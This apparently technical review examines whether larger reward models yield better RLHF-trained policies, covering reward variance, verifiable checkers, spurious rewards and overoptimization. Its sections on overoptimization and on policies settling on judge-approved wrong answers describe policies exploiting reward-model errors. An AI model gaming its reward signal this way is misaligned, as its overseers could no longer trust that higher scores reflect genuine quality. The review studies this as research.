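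Being able to solve a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for judging answers to it. Qwen2 72B could recognise correct Sudoku grids far more often than it could produce them. Qwen1.5 14B solved 64 per cent of GSM8K questions, compared with 53 per cent for the 7B version, but was a worse judge in one of Song and colleagues' tests. When each model kept the fifth of its answers that it rated most likely to be correct, accuracy rose by 7.4 points for the 7B model and fell by 5.6 for the 14B one. When the 14B model reasoned before giving a verdict, its checks raised accuracy, but by only 1.8 points.

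A larger reward model therefore has more knowledge available, but how much of it the model uses depends on how it reaches its judgement.

### When the reward and the benchmark agree

GSM8K checks only the final number, so a reward model that gives higher scores to correct answers trains the policy to do what the benchmark measures. With essays, the reward model and the grader may score different qualities, so an essay that the reward model scores higher may not get a higher grade.

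This can hide a gain, but it does not explain why mathematics improved more than chat in Ivison and colleagues' main comparison, where GPT-4 supplied both the preference labels and the AlpacaEval grades. With longer training, GSM8K scores fell while AlpacaEval scores kept improving, which suggests that the reward did not track mathematical correctness very closely.

The ROUGE-L experiment is also evidence against this explanation. Swamy and colleagues used ROUGE-L both to label the training pairs and to grade the policy, and training through a reward model still did no better than ordinary DPO.

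### Why factual recall gains less

Reward models might seem well suited to facts, since recognising a name is often easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* with 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They fine-tuned eight open models, from 3B to 14B, on ten differently worded sentences per fact. Throughout training, they asked each model to supply the answer and, separately, to judge a proposed one.

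Every model learned to recognise the answers before it could produce them. Partway through training, recognition could be well above chance while recall was close to zero. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions, which seems to contradict this, but they had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues gave models a proposed answer to judge. If the policy never writes the right name, p is 0 and the formula gives no gain even for a perfect judge. A model that writes a wrong name because it assigns that name the highest probability is also likely to approve it afterwards.

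A larger reward model may encode facts that the policy does not. It could then reward a lucky guess, but the policy would learn only that one fact, so its test scores would improve only if the training prompts covered the facts in the test. By contrast, a habit such as writing out each step of a calculation helps with thousands of different problems. None of these studies tested this difference directly, but it would explain why policies' MMLU scores stayed flat even though larger reward models were much better at judging answers to knowledge questions.

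Judges also have difficulty when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Training could also raise mathematics scores by getting the policy to use skills it already has, which is called elicitation. Ivison and colleagues noticed that their PPO policies were far more likely than their DPO policies to reason step by step, even without examples of such reasoning in the prompt. They suggest that this may explain PPO's advantage in reasoning.

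Answer format can have a similar effect. In Song and colleagues' repeated rounds, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the checks could explain, because they also learned to present the final answer in the form the grader accepted.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found more striking evidence that Qwen2.5-Math models could become substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or incorrect, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. By the two-answer formula, a random reward should add nothing and a reward for wrong answers should do harm, so something other than the information in the reward must have improved the scores.

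*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with GRPO on two model families. One reward was randomly 1 or 0. Another went to answers that matched a wrong answer chosen by majority vote among the model's own attempts. Both rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse.

Part of the increase came from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, and it did much worse when the team put each question in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy that the untrained model had without that format.

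The other cause Wu and colleagues identify is memorisation. They gave the models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced none exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly. Many of the MATH-500 problems were evidently in Qwen's training data.

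The team then generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged its performance. This is good evidence that a model learns something from informative rewards that it does not learn from random ones. However, long arithmetic expressions test a much narrower skill than competition problems.

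Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also attributes the effect to memorised answers and claims to identify the layers that retrieve them. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead points to the training algorithm, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the policy spreads its probabilities. Its researchers believe that their training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, but that would not show that the test questions were new to the model.

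These results are a reason to distrust small gains by Qwen2.5 policies on old benchmarks. They are a weaker objection to the 2024 comparisons of reward model size, because Ivison and colleagues trained Llama policies and Hou and colleagues trained GLM4. In addition, a format effect that occurs with any reward would raise scores under both the small and the large reward model, so the difference between the scores would stay the same.

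Elicitation could still explain that difference if the larger reward model favoured step-by-step answers more consistently. Researchers could test this by comparing policies that all answer in the same step-by-step format, with a random-reward run as a baseline.

### Training with an answer checker

For mathematics, the usual answer checker extracts the final answer, compares it with the known one, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In the two-answer calculation, the checker's accuracy, a, is close to 1. At a pass rate of 0.46, a = 1 gives a gain of 25 points, compared with 15 for a reward model with 80 per cent accuracy. A checker also uses almost no computing power and needs no preference data.

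Ai2 used rewards of this kind in the last stage of training Tülu 3. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with checkers for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. More recent work does the same, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and the Nvidia recipe that kept mathematics away from its reward model.

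Shen and colleagues, at ByteDance, combined checkers with a generative reward model to train policies of about 25B and 150B parameters. For reasoning tasks, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a known solution. For other tasks, it compared the policy's answer with the best of several answers from the starting model, as chosen by a scalar reward model. The checkers were the hardest for the policy to exploit, followed by the generative reward model with known solutions and then the same model without them.

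In the team's first run, coding and mathematics scores rose steadily, which the team attributes to these tasks having known answers. But the evidence for mathematics is unclear, because elsewhere the paper lists it among the abilities that improved at first and then declined. In later runs, the team trained on code first, then added mathematics and finally the other tasks. Overall scores improved, but the team had also changed how it selected prompts, so the order of training was not the only cause.

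Even a much larger judge may be a poor substitute for known answers. Song and colleagues trained a 7B policy over several rounds, using a 72B model to check its solutions. The policy became less likely to solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because it settled on wrong answers that the 72B model had marked correct. This did not happen when they checked solutions against known answers.

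Ivison and colleagues got their best GSM8K result by training on GSM8K questions. These come with answers, so a developer today could check the model's answers against those instead of using a reward model. In 2024, the clearest sign that a larger reward model could help came from mathematics, which is now one of the subjects where developers least need a learned reward.

A checker can't replace a reward model for every kind of mathematics. It needs a known answer to every training question, and it fully rewards a correct result reached by faulty reasoning. Proofs and explanations have no single final answer to compare. A larger judge may still help where correct answers can take many forms, as it did when Ma and colleagues used language models to compare AutoTool's answers with the known ones.

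### What verifiability does not explain

Larger reward models left coding performance about the same in experiments by Ivison and colleagues and by Nvidia. Tests can check a program as objectively as a known answer can check a sum, so verifiability alone doesn't explain why mathematics improved.

One reason is that the reward model has to judge a program by reading it, without running the tests, and a single wrong character can make a program fail. Even when an outside checker can reliably verify answers to a task, a learned reward model may judge them inaccurately.

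Poor judgement of code may not be the whole problem, though. Ivison and colleagues' larger UltraFeedback reward model was about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which are mostly code. At a pass rate near one half, that should raise the policy's coding average by about 5 points, but the average did not rise. Either the extra accuracy did not carry over to the policy's own programs, or training did not make use of it.

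PPO generally had little effect on coding. The average coding score was 45.1 before training. Across five preference data sets, it averaged 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. PPO therefore beat DPO by 2.9 points, but more than half of that gap came from DPO making the policy worse. This left only a small gain for a larger reward model to build on.

The prompts were probably part of the reason, since UltraFeedback covers general requests. Larger reward models did improve code in the studies by Hou and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, where programming was a larger part of the training.

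In both studies that found gains, the reward model's training labels came from tests or known results. Being able to check answers may therefore help a larger reward model mainly by providing cleaner training data. But a developer who has tests for every training problem can also use them directly as the reward, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments this came within 2 points of the result with the best reward model.

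## Why a more accurate reward model can fail to train a better policy

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that was more accurate on pairs made up mostly of code did not train a policy that wrote better programs. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, but the policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own answers to the same prompt. The reward model may put those answers in the right order but give them almost equal scores, or it may score them badly even though it is accurate on the test pairs.

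### Correct order, weak signal

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, no matter how accurately it ranks them. The paper measures the spread of scores by reward variance, which for a single prompt is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy.

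Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability 0.1, a fair one with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.6.

| Answer | Probability | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

Reward model A orders every pair correctly. Its mean score is 0.505, so its variance is

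0.1 × 0.015² + 0.3 × 0.005² + 0.6 × 0.005² = 0.000045

Reward model B wrongly scores the bad answer above the fair one. Its mean score is 0.16, and its variance is nearly 1,800 times as large:

0.1 × 0.84² + 0.3 × 0.16² + 0.6 × 0.06² = 0.080

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, change an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below the mean. The good answer is 0.015 above the mean under A and 0.84 above it under B. The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number per answer. If a good answer counts as 1, a fair one as 0.5 and a bad one as 0, this policy's average quality at the start of training rises 12 times as fast under B as under A, despite B's mistake.

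### The bound and its assumptions

Let t be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount γ. Razin and colleagues prove that

t ≥ C / V^(1/3), where C = min{1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β))} / (8L²J²)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. β is the KL penalty coefficient, L is the maximum answer length, and J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy reward used in training. When V is low, the gradient is small, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly.

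The proof assumes rewards between −1 and 1, exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. The theorem does cover ordinary language models, which write one token at a time.

The bound guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but training can also be slow when variance is high. The minimum time depends fairly weakly on variance because of the cube root, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 lengthens the minimum time by a factor of 10. With answers of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is about 2 million, so the formula can't be used to predict actual training time.

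Two further theorems use the simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer. The first shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a reward model that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly can improve it quickly if it scores a single good answer far above the rest. The second shows that the same reward model can work well for one policy while training stalls for another, because the only answers it scores differently are ones the second policy almost never writes.

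Unlike PPO, best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why both 2024 teams gained more from best-of-N than from PPO.

### What the experiments found

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The share of prompts with answers from the policy was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on the training set. The remaining prompts used UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the answers in perfect order but removes most of the separation between their scores on those prompts.

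The team trained the policy with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The sixth reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the five learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gold reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

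The team first put all the reward models on the same scale, using 10 answers to each of 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that about 63 per cent of the spread in scores is between answers to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts. For ArmoRM the figure was only 0.256, so most of the spread in its scores was between prompts, which gives the policy no guidance on how to answer a given prompt.

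The table shows how well each measure predicted the rise in gold reward after half a pass through the prompts, in the main experiment and three repeats. Accuracy is measured on the policy's own answers, except in the last column, which averages reward variance with accuracy on both the policy's and UltraFeedback's answers.

| Policy | Reward variance | Accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
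| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The main experiment gave by far the strongest result for variance alone. The combined measure predicted better than variance alone in all four experiments, which makes sense because training a policy requires a signal that is both strong and correct. But each correlation rests on about six reward models, one of which was built to show the effect. With six models, even the main experiment's rank correlation of 0.71 for variance would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

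These experiments don't show that a larger reward model separates answers better. In another test, with four public reward models and six policies, the two 2B reward models had the highest and the lowest variance for every policy. The largest reward model, an 8B model from Ai2, was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but trained the best policy in only one of six cases, while a 3B model did so in four. The four reward models differ in training data as well as size.

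### When training standardises the scores

In the example above, GRPO's usual standardising within each prompt gives the following scores, if the group is large enough to reflect the probabilities.

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +2.24 | +2.96 |
| Fair | +0.75 | −0.56 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.21 |

Both reward models' scores now have a variance of 1. The good answer's probability rises at almost the same rate under each, but A also scores fair answers above bad ones, so average quality rises about 3.5 times as fast under A. Standardising therefore reverses the earlier result, and A, the more accurate reward model, now improves the policy faster.

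Dividing by the standard deviation should also remove the effect found in the ArmoRM experiment. The division cancels out multiplying every score for a prompt by 0.001, so ArmoRM and its weakened copy would give nearly the same training signal.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with the four public reward models. Each cell below gives the reward variance, then the rise in gold reward.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
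|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405, 0.131 | 0.500, 0.290 | 0.261, 0.150 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528, 0.067 | 0.562, 0.281 | 0.323, 0.159 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544, 0.101 | 0.600, 0.274 | 0.299, 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549, 0.080 | 0.644, 0.279 | 0.336, 0.140 |

The reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest rise for two policies and the second largest for the third. Several of the differences are within the variation between runs, but there is no sign that higher variance helped. The proxy reward, however, rose most under the reward model with the highest variance, partly because the same change in the answers produces a larger rise when the scores are more spread out.

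This is expected if the GRPO runs sampled two answers per prompt, as the RLOO runs did. Standardising two rewards always gives one answer +1 and the other −1, however far apart the rewards were, so apart from the KL penalty, training depends only on which answer scores higher.

Part of the argument still holds when rewards are standardised. If all the answers in a group are equally good, a reward model will still score them slightly differently, and standardising makes these meaningless differences as large as real differences in quality. In the example, four sampled answers are all of the same quality about 14 per cent of the time. Razin and colleagues similarly warn that scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise in the gradient along with the signal. The reward model's usefulness then depends on how much of the spread within a prompt reflects quality, and so on how accurately it compares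 the policy's own answers when they are close in quality.

The dependence on the policy survives too, since GRPO still learns only from answers that the policy writes.

Low variance may therefore explain some of the earlier results better than others. It could have contributed in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, which used one answer per prompt and so could not standardise rewards within a prompt. It is a poor explanation for the small gains Hou and colleagues found, because they rescaled the rewards within each group. It can't explain why Thinking judges trained worse policies than Answer-Only judges, because online DPO uses only which answer in each pair ranked higher.

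### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three small language models, T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They ran separate experiments with rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness.

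The reward models were all the same size. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by saving each reward model at different points in its training.

| Quality rewarded | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the model that graded the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49 to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64 to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44 to 70% | 70.9% |

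For every quality and every policy size, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. The team suggests that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that trained the best policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, which fits the argument about variance, but for factuality its rewards were less varied.

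The experiment is too weak to show that moderate accuracy is best. The graders were barely more accurate than the best reward models tested and were wrong in 22 to 30 per cent of cases, so they could easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order. The settings list only one random seed, so the variation between runs was not measured.

Choosing the best result from many runs also favours the middle of the accuracy range. If accuracy made no difference and the team had compared ten saved versions of the reward model, the most accurate one would have ranked first only one time in ten. A fairer test would train several policies with each version and compare the averages. Accuracy also changed only with training time, so any other effect of longer training could have caused the result.

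The study supports the narrower conclusion that the most accurate saved version of a reward model isn't always the best one for training a policy. It provides little evidence about reward model size, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of variation in size among its limitations.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, varied accuracy in a more controlled way by training ten reward models from the same 8B Llama 3 model and reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the possible gain in gold reward that the policy achieved.

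Reward model accuracy predicted policy performance moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still perform very differently. The test was favourable to accuracy as a predictor, because the reward models differed only in the amount of random error in their labels.

The link between reward model accuracy and PPO results was weakest in mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. Accuracy on safety pairs correlated more strongly with the PPO mathematics results, at 0.31. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO. If so, a larger reward model that judges mathematics better may not improve the policy's mathematics when the training prompts are mixed.

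Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged policies by users' votes instead of a gold reward model's scores. They had nine public reward models each score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they labeled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and an answer of randomly chosen rank as rejected. They then used DPO to train a policy on each reward model's pairs and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

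Three families of reward model each appeared in two sizes. Accuracy in the table is the average on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward models | Accuracy, smaller → larger | Arena score of the policy, smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 8B and 70B | 62% → 69% | 1209 → 1216 |
| InternLM2, 7B and 20B | 60% → 63% | 1204 → 1173 |
| Skywork, 8B and 27B | 61% → 56% | 1176 → 1173 |

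The starting policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the InternLM2 difference is clearly larger than that margin, and in that case the larger, more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. The policy trained with the largest of the nine reward models, Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored 1172, no better than before training. Across the nine, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the Arena score is −0.28, too weak to distinguish from zero.

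Low reward variance can't explain these results, because DPO uses only the order of two scores, not the size of the gap between them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the nine reward models also differ in their training data and the team trained only one policy with each. But it shows that people can't rely on parameter count when choosing among public reward models.

Frick and colleagues then looked for tests that would have predicted the votes. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted them best. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores, while RewardBench scores had a negative correlation. But with only nine reward models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best measure probably predicts less well than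 its correlation suggests.

They found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. They attribute this to the policy's ability to exploit any weakness during training. A larger reward model with a higher average could therefore be a worse choice if it does much worse in one category.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports best-of-N and PPO results for eight strong reward models in its on-policy group (those that match the policy they train). The correlations below are calculated from its published scores.

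| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score and best-of-N result | 0.35 |
| RewardBench 2 score and PPO result | −0.22 |
| Best-of-N result and PPO result | 0.01 |

The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the PPO results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained the best policy, though the policies were so similar that their order may be mostly chance. These figures suggest that among good reward models, 10 more points on a benchmark may bring no visible improvement in the policy. They don't show that benchmarks are useless for rejecting poor reward models.

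### Test pairs and the policy's own answers

*RewardBench 2* identifies how well a reward model matches the policy as a factor to consider alongside benchmark scores. A reward model built on the same base model as the policy is more likely to match it. A high-scoring reward model from another family may be a worse choice, so replacing a small matched reward model with a larger unmatched one changes both the size and the match.

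The match between benchmark pairs and the policy's own answers could matter partly because benchmark pairs often come from several models of different ability or contain errors added on purpose. A policy's own answers to a prompt share its style and many of its mistakes. In the main Pythia experiment, Razin and colleagues measured accuracy both on benchmark pairs and on pairs of the policy's own answers.

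| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The reward model that scored highest on UltraFeedback's answers was the worst at judging the policy's answers. Using the policy's answers for half of the training prompts raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 5.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback's by only 0.4 points. The 5.3-point gain is slightly larger than the average gain on objective tests from using a 72B reward model instead of a 7B one in the *WorldPM* experiments.

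Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. It raised the rank correlation between accuracy and results from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The two studies' findings may differ because they made their reward models differently. Random labelling errors probably harm a reward model's judgement of all answers equally, so almost any test pairs would reveal them. Training on different answers makes a reward model better at judging some answers and worse at judging others, so the choice of test pairs matters much more.

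How informative a pair was also depended on the quality of its answers. For PPO, the most informative pairs contained one of the best answers and a middling one, because training moves the policy toward high-scoring answers. For best-of-N, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. A reward model that is good at rejecting obviously bad answers may therefore look accurate but help little once the policy has stopped writing them.

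### What to measure before paying for a larger reward model

The easiest useful test is to sample about ten answers from the policy for each of a few hundred training prompts, then score them with both the small and the large reward model. This needs no training and, at first, no labels. If the two reward models order 98 per cent of the answer pairs the same way, their accuracies across all the pairs can differ by at most 2 points.

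Labels are only needed where the two disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of the pairs, and the larger one is right in a fraction w of these disagreements, then

gain in accuracy = d(2w − 1)

Suppose a larger and a smaller reward model disagree on 10 per cent of pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and the larger model is right in 70 per cent of those disagreements. Its accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher. By the earlier two-answer formula, using the larger model to select answers would raise a policy's pass rate of 0.5 by about 2 points. Around 100 labelled disagreements are enough to distinguish 70 per cent from an even split. The developer should check accuracy separately on the best answers and on each type of prompt, since an average can hide a weakness in either.

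The same scores show how much of the variation in each reward model's scores is between answers to the same prompt. This matters most for algorithms that do not standardise rewards. With GRPO, which does standardise them, it is more useful to count the prompts on which all the answers are about equally good, because no reward model can provide much useful signal there. If there are many such prompts, harder prompts or a more varied policy may help more than a larger reward model.

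A reasonable next step is to test the larger reward model with best-of-N on the developer's own task. If it doesn't select better answers, it is unlikely to train a better policy, but the results so far show that better selection doesn't guarantee a better policy. The final check is a short training run with each reward model, repeated with several random seeds. The KL penalty should be tuned separately for each reward model, and something other than the two reward models should grade the results. The comparison should also include a small reward model retrained on the policy's own answers, which may provide a similar gain at much lower cost. The answer may also change with the policy, so a result from one policy should not decide whether to use a larger reward model for the next.

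## How reward model size affects overoptimization

How much a larger reward model appears to help depends partly on when training stops, because a short run may end before the policy learns to exploit a smaller reward model's errors.

Every reward model scores some answers higher than they deserve. Stronger optimization for high scores turns up more of these overrated answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from best-of-N with a reward model of only 12 million parameters. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the highest-scoring was "A sponge", at 0.23. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, used as the measure of true quality, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

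The larger model's scores were also imperfect. Of 30,000 answers, the small reward model scored one about a pothole highest, and the larger model scored that answer above the one about the sponge.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Part of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose that the proxy reward equals an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings an expected gain in quality of

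Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the reward model's error has a quarter of the variance of answer quality, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to an average quality gain of 0.8 points. Halving the error variance raises that gain to 0.89. This kind of noise wastes some of the training, but a higher proxy reward still means a better answer on average, so the noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

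Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the reward model has learned to reward length, the policy can write answers far longer than any in that data, past the point where extra words help. A larger reward model could score both familiar and unfamiliar answers more accurately. Better scoring of unfamiliar answers may explain why answer length stayed steadier with Nvidia's 72B reward model than with the 7B one.

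### A test with a known standard of quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

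They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty. The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas described it well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β makes the gold reward start falling sooner. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient.) The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

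The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N, this gives

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, it gives

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

### What a larger proxy changes

With both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. With reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, so larger proxies did better only because their β was smaller.

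The paper shows the coefficients only in graphs, so the values in this example are illustrative. Suppose α is 0.5 for both proxy reward models, and β is 0.20 for the small one and 0.16 for the large one.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, small proxy | Gold reward, large proxy | Advantage of large proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 0.90 (peak) | 1.17 | 0.27 |
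| 70 | 8.37 | 0.63 | 1.34 (peak) | 0.71 |
| 144 | 12.00 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

Reducing β by a fifth moves the peak to a KL divergence about 3.5 times as high. If each run stops at its own peak, the larger proxy reward model's advantage is 0.44. The advantage would look negligible if both runs stopped at a KL divergence of 4, and nearly three times as large if both stopped at 144.

The larger proxy's advantage at any distance d is the difference between the two values of β multiplied by d log d. This advantage is zero at a KL divergence of 1 and grows after that, so a larger proxy helps mainly in long or weakly constrained training.

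### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence for best-of-N directly:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the initial policy is 1.84 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. If the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 4, best-of-N would need about 147 answers per prompt to reach the peak. The best-of-16 tests by Ivison and colleagues therefore provide little evidence of how well their reward models resist overoptimization.

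Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise, so these distances are not comparable between the two methods. Their results look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, where PPO gave less gold reward than best-of-N at first but reached a higher peak. In the 2024 studies of reward model size, however, best-of-N improved benchmark scores more than PPO did.

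### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no formula for this as neat as the one for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons instead of once lowered the average held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

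Above that threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as the amount of data grew. The team also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss resist overoptimization equally well, whatever their sizes. If so, a developer could decide based on cost whether to use more data or a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that a 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Larger policies also gained less in Hou and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that greater exploitation of the reward model is not the reason, but they cover only two policy sizes.

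In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Lambert instead describes a higher penalty as reducing overoptimization at a given KL divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model only twice the size of its largest proxy, and both came from the GPT-3 family. The two models may have shared mistakes, which would have gone undetected because the experiment treated the gold model's scores as correct.

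### Checking a policy against a held-out reward model

Bai and colleagues ran a similar test on real human preferences. They split their data in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, up to 52B parameters, on each half. They then trained policies against the reward models from one half and scored those policies with the reward models from the other. If a policy has exploited mistakes specific to its own reward model, the held-out reward model should score it lower.

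The two scores agreed early in training. In one set of runs, they began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, and the held-out reward model gave the lower score.

To test the effect of reward model size, the team trained policies of all seven sizes against the 52B reward model, then trained each policy size against a reward model of its own size. Training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, as scored by the held-out 52B model. Each policy size appeared in both sets of runs, so policy size can't explain the result.

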